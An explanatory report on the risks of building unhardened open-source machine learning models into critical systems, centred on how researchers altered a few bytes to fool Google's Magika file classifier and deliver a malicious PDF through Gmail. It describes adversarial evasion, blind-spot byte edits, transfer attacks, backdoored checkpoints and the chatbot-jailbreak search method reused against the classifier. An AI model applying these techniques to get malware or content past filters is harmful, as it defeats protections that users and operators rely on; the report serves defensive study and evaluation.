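# Security risks of using unhardened open-source machine learning components in critical systems

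## What does it mean for a critical system to rely on a model that was not hardened?

Many security and safety systems contain a machine learning model that somebody else trained. Training a good model takes data, computing power and specialists, while anyone can download a finished one from a public collection. An organisation that needs to sort files or recognise objects in pictures often takes a public model, checks that it gives the right answers on ordinary data, and connects it to the rest of the system. That check does not show how the model behaves when somebody is trying to make it give wrong answers.

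Suppose an online marketplace bans gun sales. Its engineers download a public image classifier and find that it labels 98 out of 100 test photographs correctly. They set up the site to send any listing whose photograph is labelled "gun" to a human reviewer and publish all other listings automatically. A seller then changes the colour values in a photograph of a pistol, by amounts too small for a buyer to notice, until the classifier labels it "hairdryer" and the listing goes live. The seller did this without breaking into the marketplace's systems, and the marketplace's own code worked as intended. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar real case, in which altered files got past Magika, the open-source file classifier in Gmail's malware filter.

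The classifier in the example is a *component*, a trained model and its loading and preprocessing code, used as part of a larger system. The marketplace is the *integrator*, the organisation that builds the component into its own system. The *maintainer* is whoever publishes and updates the classifier, whether a large company or a single student. A component is *hardened* if it was designed and tested to keep working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Nobody had hardened the marketplace's classifier or promised to do so.

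When a critical system relies on an unhardened model, its security depends on a part that nobody prepared for attack. Security engineers call the parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure its *trusted computing base*. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on these parts, not that they are trustworthy. The marketplace's rule put the classifier in the trusted computing base, because one wrong label is enough to put a gun on sale. If a reviewer also checked every listing from a new seller, security would depend much less on the label.

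The word "open" covers two things that a maintainer can publish separately. *Open-source code* is program text that anyone may read, alter and reuse. *Open weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, offered for download. An integrator who gets only the weights can run the model without knowing what data it was trained on, while one who gets only the code has to find data and train the model. A programmer can spot a dangerous line by reading a loading script, but people mostly cannot tell from the weights how a model will respond to an input its makers never tried.

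### Attacks and attackers

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, while keeping the input's real function or meaning. The retouched pistol qualifies because buyers still see a pistol, but a photograph blurred past recognition would not. *Evasion* is an attack that uses such inputs to cause wrong outputs from a model already in use.

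In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker alters the data a model learns from, which changes how the finished model behaves. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored gun classifier might work correctly except on photographs with a small yellow square in one corner. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, but an attacker can also supply a model that already contains one (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*).

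How an attacker attempts evasion depends on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the model's responses. They can experiment on the target directly or try a *transfer attack*, which is prepared on another model in the hope that it will also work on the target. A *substitute model* is one that the attacker trains to stand in for the secret target.

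A *threat model* specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Grosse and colleagues classify attackers' goals using the standard categories of computer security. An attack on availability makes the whole system perform so badly that it becomes useless, an attack on integrity produces particular wrong answers while everything else keeps working, and an attack on confidentiality extracts secrets such as the training data. The gun seller is attacking integrity, may know the classifier's parameters because they are public, and can change the listing's photograph but not the training data or the marketplace's code. "Robust" has no definite meaning without a threat model, because a classifier may tolerate faint changes to every pixel and still fail on a pistol with a sticker on the grip.

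### Fragile models, tampered models and faulty software

An honest maintainer can publish a fragile model, because ordinary training rewards only correct answers on ordinary data. The integrator's copy of such a model matches the file the maintainer uploaded, and it contains no malware for a scanner to find.

A tampered model is one that somebody has deliberately made misbehave by altering its weights or training data. It may look better than a fragile one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites a demonstration in which a maliciously trained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) passed standard validation even though the attacker could control it with chosen inputs. A digital signature from the maintainer reveals tampering after publication, but it doesn't help if the maintainer is the attacker or unknowingly trained the model on data that somebody else had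 poisoned.

The software around the model can also have ordinary bugs, such as a loader that runs any program an attacker has hidden in a model file. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) separates these traditional vulnerabilities from attacks on models and data. The distinction matters because a software patch fixes the bug but leaves the model as fragile as before. Software protections seem to reassure users about more than the software. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a study in which people saw short scripts that load a shared model, some with a security-labelled setting switched on. The setting raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 in one of two comparisons and by more in the other. Some comfort is reasonable, but such a setting only controls how the model is loaded, so the marketplace's classifier will still label the retouched pistol a hairdryer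 however safely it is loaded.

Specialists differ on what counts as a security problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) counts both inherent defects and outside attacks as sources of insecurity. Fragility is hard to classify because it is an inherent property of the model but may do no visible harm until someone attacks it.

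### Why clean accuracy is a poor guide to resistance

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs, not altered by an attacker, that a model classifies correctly. Suppose a test set has $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and write $f$ for the model. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

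*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each of them within a stated limit. With $\delta_i$ for the change to input $i$ and $\varepsilon$ for the limit,

$$A_{\text{robust}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i].$$

The minimum means that an input counts toward robust accuracy only if the model gets every permitted version of it right. Since a change of zero is always permitted, robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. It can be far lower, even zero for a model with 99% clean accuracy.

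Evaluators can rarely compute the minimum exactly for a large network. Instead, they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

A small calculation shows how the two quantities can differ. A hypothetical classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "gun" when the total is above zero. A photograph of a pistol scores 1, and an attacker may change each input value by 0.02.

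The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.002 off the score. That is nothing much by itself, but all 1,000 changes push the same way, and the score drops by 2, from 1 to −1. A tester who changes the same values by the same amount, up or down on the toss of a coin, gets contributions of the same size with random signs, and these mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

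$$\text{chosen: } 1000\times 0.1\times 0.02 = 2,\qquad \text{random: } \sqrt{1000}\times 0.1\times 0.02\approx 0.06.$$

The tester sees the score vary between roughly 0.94 and 1.06. In a million random trials, the largest shift would be around 0.3 and the label would never change, so the tester would truthfully report that the model tolerates noise. Yet an attacker could flip the label with changes only slightly larger than 0.01. The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes grows with the size of the input. With 100,000 values, fewer than a small colour photograph holds, the attacker's changes shift the score by 200 and random changes shift it by about 0.6.

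The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which gives the general formula for the shift as the size of the change, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the altered input to cross the classifier's boundary while staying on the correct side of the true boundary between the classes. This excludes cases where the attacker has turned the picture into a picture of something else.

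Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the worst direction for the classifier. People can still read digits altered that much. A neural network that recognises handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers, so an integrator who checked for unsure answers would have caught few of the attacks. Networks trained on images with random noise still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered images, depending on the type of noise. Random noise is a weak remedy, and a weak test, because it rarely shifts the pixels in the worst direction. With *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples along with ordinary data,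 the error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%.

The arithmetic above holds for linear classifiers but does not fully explain deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear account also applied to deep networks because designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that, around a given input, the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The practical lesson still holds, since the control experiment used a deep network and random noise failed there too.

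Clean accuracy does not even rank candidate models reliably. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, adapted three public image models to handwritten digits, much as an integrator would. The models scored between 99.4% and 99.7% on ordinary images, but under one attack their lowest accuracies ranged from 21% to 70%. These numbers are rough, because the model that did best under that attack did worst under a simpler attack that ought to be weaker, which suggests a problem in the method. Still, nobody could have predicted the spread from the clean accuracies.

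### Accuracy and robustness can compete

Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show whether a model is robust to attack, and training for both is difficult because they often compete. A hypothetical gun detector that uses two measurements shows why. Measurement A averages +1 for guns and −1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages +0.1 for guns and −0.1 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its random variation is independent of A's. Either measurement alone classifies 84% of ordinary inputs correctly. The best rule for ordinary inputs combines them, giving B ten times the weight of A to compensate for its smaller scale, and classifies 92% correctly.

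An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.2 barely affects A but can reverse B, whose signal is only 0.1. Because the rule relies heavily on B, its accuracy falls to 44%, worse than a coin toss. A rule that ignores B gets 84% on ordinary inputs and 79% under attack. More training data would not help the first rule, which already assumes perfect knowledge of how both measurements behave. It is fragile because it uses every signal that helps on ordinary inputs, including those an attacker can easily reverse.

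*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a result of this type for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind today's language models, when they have to tell apart two overlapping groups of data points. In this setting, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. In Kumano's formula, the best robust rule weights every measurement as if it were noisier than it is by the same fixed amount, which reduces the weight on measurements like B the most.

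The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy does not always appear. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy, cutting errors on ordinary images from 0.94% to 0.84%. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a clear trade-off on harder images when it compared 186 hardened image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. On average, the hardened models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark.

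The other part of the trade-off is their robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, respectively, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker can change each colour value only by a limited amount, measured on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Hardened models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
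|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so these July 2026 figures probably also hold for 2025. After a decade of work, an attacker limited to faint changes can still defeat the best hardened model on about a quarter of very small pictures. This is worse for a filter than it sounds, because the figure is an average over all pictures, and an attacker can try several and use the one that works.

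Real attackers need not keep to the evaluators' limit either. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied deployed systems with millions of users from the inside and concluded that the standard threat model fits few of them. Most attackers who matter cannot make tiny adjustments to a model's exact input, and they are not restricted to small changes. They may show the model something its designers did not anticipate, such as a road sign projected onto the tarmac. High robust accuracy is good evidence that a model can withstand the changes its evaluators permitted, but weak evidence that it can withstand other changes.

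### Why integrators choose on accuracy

Integrators can easily find a model's accuracy. Evtimov and colleagues describe a research culture that regards a problem as solved once some model does well enough on the benchmark. Accuracy is harder to interpret for hardened models because, as Bunzel notes, papers on robustness rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. A buyer who reads that a hardened model scores 84% therefore cannot tell whether hardening lowered accuracy by two points or ten. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models, found that popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. This correlation does not show why anyone chose a model, but a busy engineer can at least see good documentation.

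Computing and speed requirements also discourage hardening. Adversarial training has to search for a damaging change to each training example before the model can learn from it, and Kumano observes that developers generally have to repeat this search for every new task. An integrator who downloaded a model to avoid training will be reluctant to do this. Hardened models can also take a lot of computation to run. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 94 layers, even though its input images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and a filter that must respond within milliseconds may be unable to use a network that large.

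Many integrators also lacked the knowledge to ask for a hardened model. The classic evidence for this is now dated. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and one security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Two organisations built their models from scratch, while the others used public frameworks or bought machine learning as a service. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already withstood attacks because large companies had released them. That assumption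 is reasonable for ordinary software but was wrong for models, and it largely explains how an unhardened component ends up in a trusted computing base without anyone deciding to put it there.

The sample was small, mostly American and European, and included no start-ups. Later studies found broadly similar results. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 practitioners, who put functionality first and set security aside. In the paper's own survey, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but had no significant association with a background in machine learning. The survey had only 12 respondents, recruited around 2023, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is concerning because machine learning engineers often choose the model.

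Practitioners have some reason to discount academic attacks. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that all six attacks they examined could apply to systems in use, but that research papers often assume the attacker can access more of the training data, or send the model more queries, than companies allow. This finding is less reassuring for an integrator of open weights than for a company with a private model, because an attacker can download the same weights and study them without querying the integrator's system.

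Awareness has risen since. The World Economic Forum reported that the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, though about a third still had no process for checking them before deployment. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found lower figures, perhaps because it includes many small firms. According to a summary by Intertek, a testing company, 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had any practices for managing its security risks. Lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle than money. In a Pentera survey published in The Hacker News (2026), half of the security chiefs named expertise as a top obstacle and 17% named budget, although Pentera sells security testing and has an interest in that answer. All of these surveys ask about AI in general, so a firm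 could truthfully report that it assesses its AI tools if it had only read a chatbot's privacy terms and never tested whether the classifier in its own upload filter could be fooled.

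## How did an open-source file classifier weaken Gmail's malware filter?

Magika is a small neural network that identifies a file's type from its contents. Google released it in February 2024 for anyone to download, and Gmail used it to help decide which malware scanner should examine each attachment. A team from Google and Google DeepMind later found that changing a few bytes of a file was usually enough to make Magika misidentify it, and they used this to get a malicious PDF through Gmail. Because Google both maintained Magika and used it in Gmail, the team could study the public model and the mail system together, which outside researchers can rarely do.

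### A fast and accurate classifier

An email filter has to identify a file's type from its contents, because a sender can rename "invoice.exe" to "invoice.pdf" or delete the extension. The traditional tool for this is `file`, a Unix program from the 1970s that compares a file's contents with handwritten rules. The rules work well for formats such as PDF, which normally start with a fixed sequence of characters, and less well for program code, which has no such marker. In one example from *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), `file` recognised a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign.

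Magika identifies file types using learned patterns instead of rules. Its makers trained it on 24 million files of 113 types from the code-sharing site GitHub and from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files for malware. The model reads only 512 bytes from the start of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end (a byte is a number from 0 to 255), so large files take about as long to identify as small ones. The network uses those 1,536 numbers to calculate a probability for each type. Magika reports the most likely type if its probability clears that type's threshold, and otherwise uses a generic label for text or unknown data. The weights take up about one megabyte, and a single processor core needs about 6 milliseconds per file when processing many files in a row.

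Fratantonio and colleagues measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of files labelled "PDF" that really are PDFs, and recall is the share of real PDFs that get the label:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A tool cannot get a high F1 score by applying a label only when it is certain. For example, a tool that identifies PDFs with 99% precision but finds only half of them has an F1 score of 66%. On 1.2 million test files, Magika's average F1 score across all types was 99%. On the types that the older tools support, it beat the best of them by 12 percentage points overall, 22 points on text formats and 4 points on binary formats (those not made of readable text).

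The size of the gain varied a great deal from one type to another:

| File type | Best older tool (F1) | Magika (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PDF document | 100% | 100% |
| Windows program | 100% | 100% |
| Word document (DOCX) | 100% | 99% |
| PowerShell script | 91% | 99% |
| JavaScript | 88% | 99% |
| ZIP archive | 77% | 99% |
| Visual Basic code for Office | 51% | 99% |

Magika was much better than the older tools at identifying scripts and archives, but there was no room for improvement on PDFs and Windows programs, which the older tools already identified well.

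All of these figures describe clean accuracy. The makers left every VirusTotal sample that any antivirus engine flagged as malicious out of the dataset, because such files are more likely to disguise their type, which would have made the correct labels less certain. This was a sensible way to build a dataset, but it means the 99% figure comes from a test that excluded the kind of files a malware filter needs to catch.

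In a paragraph on "adversarial risk", Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes to a file that make the model infer the wrong type. They wrote that "significant work is required to make the approach resilient to attackers" who set out to bypass it, though they thought attackers might find it difficult to keep the altered file usable.

An integrator could easily have missed that warning. Google's launch announcement, *Magika* (2024), mentions attackers only as a reason to replace handwritten rules, which attackers constantly try to confuse. The model card (a summary of a model's uses and limits) on Google's demonstration site, also titled *Magika*, lists one limitation: the model gives a single answer even when a file is valid as two types at once.

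Five months after the launch, an outsider reported a working file that Magika misidentified (lebr0nli, 2024, *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*). A maintainer replied that such attacks were possible because Magika analyses only part of each file, which keeps it fast on files of any size. The maintainer added that the next version already identified this file correctly, but that making Magika completely attack-proof was "likely an impossible task". The correct result on this file is only weak evidence that the new version resists such attacks, because lebr0nli had designed the file to fool the old one.

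### How Gmail routes attachments

Gmail's filter works in three stages, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, which Milad Nasr and nine colleagues presented at the security conference ACM CCS in October 2025. A fast scan first looks for signatures, the obvious features of malware. If it finds none, one or more file-type detectors, including Magika, identify the attachment's type and route it to one or more specialised scanners. Each scanner then looks for sophisticated malware of one type, such as malicious PDFs.

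Google uses Magika to send each scanner only the files it specialises in, because running every scanner on every file would take too much computing power. Magika processes hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail, the storage service Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites and downloads. It takes 6 milliseconds per file, so 200 billion files a week would keep about 2,000 processor cores busy around the clock. A hypothetical scanner that took a full second per file would need about 330,000 cores to examine them all.

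Gmail adopted Magika because better routing means better scanning. Google reported that it could scan 11% more files with its specialised scanners for malicious documents, and that the share of files it could not identify fell to 3%. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sends scanners for Microsoft Office malware several million more files a day, which would have gone unscanned with older detection tools or file names alone. Magika also helps Gmail enforce its ban on attached programs when senders disguise them. The improvement in accuracy is less clear. Google reported a 50% improvement over its handwritten rules without defining the measure, while Nasr and colleagues quote the same announcement as giving a 12% gain in F1 score, which matches the benchmark.

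Magika had run in Gmail for more than six months with "no significant concerns" when Fratantonio and colleagues wrote their paper. This is reassuring about speed and ordinary mistakes, but it is little evidence that Magika resists attacks, because a malicious attachment that goes to the wrong scanner and passes does not set off an alarm.

Gmail added Magika alongside its older file type detectors. But for the types on which Magika was clearly better, the filter depended on Magika's classification, so an unhardened model became part of Gmail's trusted computing base.

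For an attacker, getting a file sent to the wrong scanner is easier than fooling the right one. Engineers design scanners for malicious PDFs with attackers in mind, so getting past one usually means laboriously disguising what the malware does. To get past the router, an attacker only has to make a PDF look like another type of file. The malicious part can stay as it is, because a scanner for Windows programs, for example, is not designed to find it. The router, Magika, was also easier to fool because it was a standard neural network that its makers had not trained to resist attack, and standard methods for fooling such networks were already available.

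The researchers presented the case as an exception to sceptics' long-standing argument that real attackers have no reason to calculate adversarial examples when cruder methods usually work. Here, calculating one looked like less work than disguising the malware.

### How the researchers fooled Magika

Seven of the ten researchers had also written the Magika paper, so most of them were attacking a model they had helped make. In their threat model, an attacker wants to email malware to a Gmail user. The attacker starts with a finished malicious file, made without regard to filters, and then alters it to avoid detection. Designing the malware to evade filters from the start might be easier, but the researchers considered two separate steps realistic because they take different skills. They also assumed that the attacker could get past the signature scan by using a file that had not appeared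 in an earlier campaign.

The main attack assumed white-box access, which was true here, though it is often an unrealistic assumption about a private company's systems. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the same model that Google offered for download. They sent several samples through Gmail, and it behaved like the public version, which supported their suspicion. An outsider with an ordinary email account could have tried the same comparison. At the time, the two models had identical parameters, so an attacker could develop the whole attack on a laptop and contact Gmail only to send the result.

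The attacker's problem can be written as a formula. Let $x$ be the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, $f(x)$ the type it reports and $y$ the correct type. Let $B$ be the set of positions the attacker may change. The attacker looks for an altered version $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\#\{i : x'_i\neq x_i\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq y\;\;\text{and}\;\; x'_i=x_i\text{ for every } i\notin B.$$

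The attacker wants to make Magika misclassify a file by changing as few bytes as possible, and only in permitted positions. Unlike the attacker in the image examples, this one can change a value by any amount, because nobody looks at an attachment's bytes.

Real attackers would not have to keep the number of altered bytes small. The researchers point out that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious, and that 100 changes are not inherently more obvious than ten. They counted bytes to measure how fragile the model is and to compare defences, so a result such as "13 bytes" shows how little it takes to fool Magika.

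Trying every possible change would take far too long. There are 391,680 ways to change one of the 1,536 bytes, and about ten quadrillion ways to change three. Anyone with the network's parameters can make the search manageable by calculating the *gradient*, which estimates how much a small change to each byte would raise or lower the network's error.

The search uses the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tries several replacement values for them, keeps the single change that most misleads the classifier, and then repeats the process on the altered file. It has to test the replacements because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and a byte may have to jump from 10 to 200. Andy Zou and colleagues devised this method, called greedy coordinate gradient, in 2023 to find text that makes chatbots comply with requests they should refuse. The researchers who attacked the file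 classifier described their attack as largely a straightforward application of it. Their main modification was to change bytes inside the file instead of adding text at the end.

In the first test, the researchers let the search change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. They used 1,130 files from Magika's own test set, ten of each type. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify over half of the files, and changing ten was enough for nearly all. The researchers first report a 90% success rate with five bytes, but they give the number as ten when they later compare the result with a defence. The difference matters little, since even ten bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads.

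An attacker needs to change so few bytes partly because Magika reads only a small part of each file. Three bytes are a millionth of a three-megabyte file but 1/512 of the network's input. Relative to that input, the changes are about as large as in attacks on other models. Reading so little makes Magika fast, but it also means an attacker knows which bytes matter and can ignore the rest.

Magika's developers screened out flagged samples when they built the test set, so the 1,130 files were not a collection of malware. The test measured how easily an attacker can change Magika's output, not how much malware would get through Gmail.

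### Keeping the altered file working

An attacker must fool the model without breaking the malicious file, because a PDF that will not open cannot harm anyone. The recipient's operating system must still recognise the file and choose the right program, and that program must be able to read the contents. Many of the changes in the first test would have violated one of these requirements.

For the second test, the researchers changed only *blind spots*, bytes that can take any value without affecting what the file does. Blind spots exist because many formats have room for comments and other optional material that the program opening the file skips. The researchers found that they could add many blind spots to files in most common binary formats. Magika's network processes these bytes like any others, so an attacker can use them to change its classification without breaking the file.

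The researchers tested the attack on seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. As Fratantonio and colleagues had expected, keeping the files usable took some work, and each format needed a separate process. The attack still succeeded against Magika 90% of the time with up to 13 changed bytes, and every time with no limit on the number of bytes. Office documents needed the most changes.

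Requiring the file to keep working raised the number of bytes needed for 90% success from five or ten to 13, which is still only 0.85% of Magika's input. This comparison is rough because the first test, without this requirement, covered all 113 file types, while the second covered only seven.

The researchers confirmed in isolated environments that the files in their proof of concept were still malicious, but they did not check this exhaustively across all seven formats. For the remaining files, the claim that they stayed malicious assumes that the blind spots were identified correctly. The researchers also expected other formats to behave similarly but did not attack them under these conditions.

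Success in this test meant only that Magika gave the wrong file type, but a mislabeled file can still reach the right scanner. For example, if Magika labeled a Word document as an Excel spreadsheet, the file might still go to a scanner that handles both. The share of files that Gmail would have misrouted could therefore be lower than 90%.

### One malicious PDF in Gmail

The 90% figure comes from tests on Magika alone. The Gmail experiment was a separate proof of concept with one malicious PDF. The paper's abstract mentions the 13 bytes, the 90% and the sending of malware over Gmail in one sentence, so readers could easily and wrongly conclude that 90% of altered malware reached an inbox.

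Gmail had other defences besides Magika, so the researchers first had to find a case in which Magika's classification affected the outcome. Gmail rejected any attachment with the extension ".exe" before Magika could examine it, and seemed to send any attachment with the extension ".pdf" to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it. The researchers therefore had to remove the file's extension.

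The researchers chose a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature scan would not stop it. They altered it until neither Magika nor traditional type detectors recognised it as a PDF, removed the extension and sent it to a second account they owned. Gmail delivered it. On Ubuntu 22, a Linux operating system, the file still opened in the PDF viewer because Ubuntu identifies files differently from Gmail. On some other systems, an attacker would have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension, and some people would be suspicious of a file without one.

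The experiment showed that the attack could work on Gmail itself, which tests on a downloaded copy of Magika could not have done, but a single success cannot establish how often it would work. The researchers state that Gmail would have detected the file without the adversarial changes, but they do not report sending an unaltered copy with its extension removed. That comparison would have separated the effect of the changed bytes from that of the missing extension. It would have been particularly useful because they had deliberately picked a PDF that other scanners missed.

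It is also unclear whether Magika made Gmail less secure. The researchers had to fool the older type detectors as well, and some of those were just as accurate on PDFs in the benchmark. Before Gmail added Magika, an attacker would have had to fool only the older detectors. Adding a fragile detector can make the routing worse if Magika's result can override the others, but not if Gmail sends a file to every scanner that any detector selects. The researchers do not describe the rule that Gmail uses.

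Google wanted Magika to recognise files whose names and obvious features could not be trusted. Magika failed to recognise one such file, a PDF, because the researchers had calculated which of its bytes to change.

### The repair and Magika 1.0

The researchers got the Gmail team's permission before the experiment and sent no malware to anyone else. They worked with Google's engineers on a fix before publishing. Google replaced Gmail's copy of Magika with a privately trained version that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before classifying them. Against this version, even an attacker with a lot of computing power succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes. The researchers say that none of the attacks in their paper still works against Gmail. They released the code for the defence but withheld the attack code, which universities can request.

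On 6 November 2025, a few weeks after the conference, Google released the first stable version of the public tool. Google reported in *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) that the tool was already being downloaded more than a million times a month. The new version recognises over 200 file types, about twice as many as the first release. Google used its Gemini models to create artificial examples of file types that had too few real ones. It also rewrote the tool's core in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and the result can identify nearly 1,000 files a second on a recent laptop.

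In its announcement of Magika 1.0, Google described the new program as secure and memory-safe and used the word "robust" for the training set. An integrator could easily take this as a promise that the model resists adversarial examples, which Google did not claim. Memory safety only prevents bugs in the code that runs the network and does not make the network itself harder to mislead.

The project's later pages make no such claim either. Google's *Magika Python Package*, the download page for version 1.0.3 from May 2026, gives an average accuracy of about 99% on Google's own test set. As of July 2026, the project's GitHub page, Google's *Magika*, gave the same figure and stated that Magika is not an official Google project and comes without any warranty of quality or fitness for a particular purpose. It also advertised that Magika helps protect users of Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, and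 that VirusTotal and abuse.ch, another service that tracks malware, have adopted it. For a busy engineer, that is a strong recommendation. However, Gmail has not run the public model since the repair, and a company that downloads Magika does not get the secret key that now protects Gmail's version.

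## How much does it help an attacker that the component is public?

How much a public model helps an attacker depends on how closely it resembles the model they want to fool. A company that runs Magika exactly as downloaded lets attackers practise on the same model that sorts its files. Many integrators expose less, because they compress, retrain or adapt a public model before using it.

An attacker with the exact parameters can prepare everything offline, as the researchers did with Gmail. Other attackers have only a public model related to the target, such as a compressed version, a copy retrained from a different random start, or the base model the integrator began with, without the *fine-tuning* (further training) that adapted it to a new task. An attacker with none of these has to learn from the target's answers to queries, and the service can charge for queries, limit them or ban the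 account.

### Why attacks transfer

In the linear gun detector described earlier, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who changes all 1,000 input values by 0.02 lowers a pistol's score from 1 to −1. Suppose the marketplace now uses a secret model of the same form, and the attacker has only the public one. The attacker chooses the direction of each change from the public weights. Where the two models' weights have the same sign, the change lowers the secret model's score by 0.002, and where the signs differ, it raises the score by 0.002. If the signs agree on a share $a$ of the inputs, the score falls by

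$$1000\times 0.1\times 0.02\times\big(a-(1-a)\big)=2(2a-1).$$

At 70% agreement, 700 changes lower the score by 1.4 and 300 raise it by 0.6, a net drop of 0.8. The pistol still scores 0.2 and keeps its label. To flip the label, the attacker only has to make the changes slightly larger, above 0.025 per value. An attacker who knows the exact weights needs changes above 0.01. At 50% agreement, the changes cancel out and the attack works no better than random noise.

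When inputs are large, even weak agreement between models helps the attacker. With 100,000 values, models that agree on only 55% of signs would give the attacker a shift of 20, compared with about 0.6 from random noise. Some agreement is likely, because models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same signals, including the ones that are easy to reverse.

A deep network has no single weight for each input feature, but its gradient plays the same role near a given input. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) compared image networks and found that the similarity of their gradients was a better predictor of how well attacks transferred than the similarity of their outputs or internal activity.

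### When a relative of the model is public

Hong and colleagues were interested in companies that keep a large model on their servers and publish a small version for phones. They tested 19 networks on two image benchmarks. Their attacker estimates the server model's gradient from its answers, using the published model as a first guess, and gives up on a picture after 4,000 queries. These are the results for one server model, a standard 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10:

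| Model the attacker holds | Average queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% |
| Different design, trained separately | 1,508 | 67% |
| Same design, trained separately | 864 | 82% |
| Copy with about half its connections removed | 15 | 100% |
| Copy with its numbers rounded to 8 bits | 14 | 100% |
| The server model itself | 14 | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that publishing a small version makes the large model up to 100 times more vulnerable, refers to the drop in the number of queries an attacker needs. The success rate rose by a factor of three or four, though it could not have risen further.

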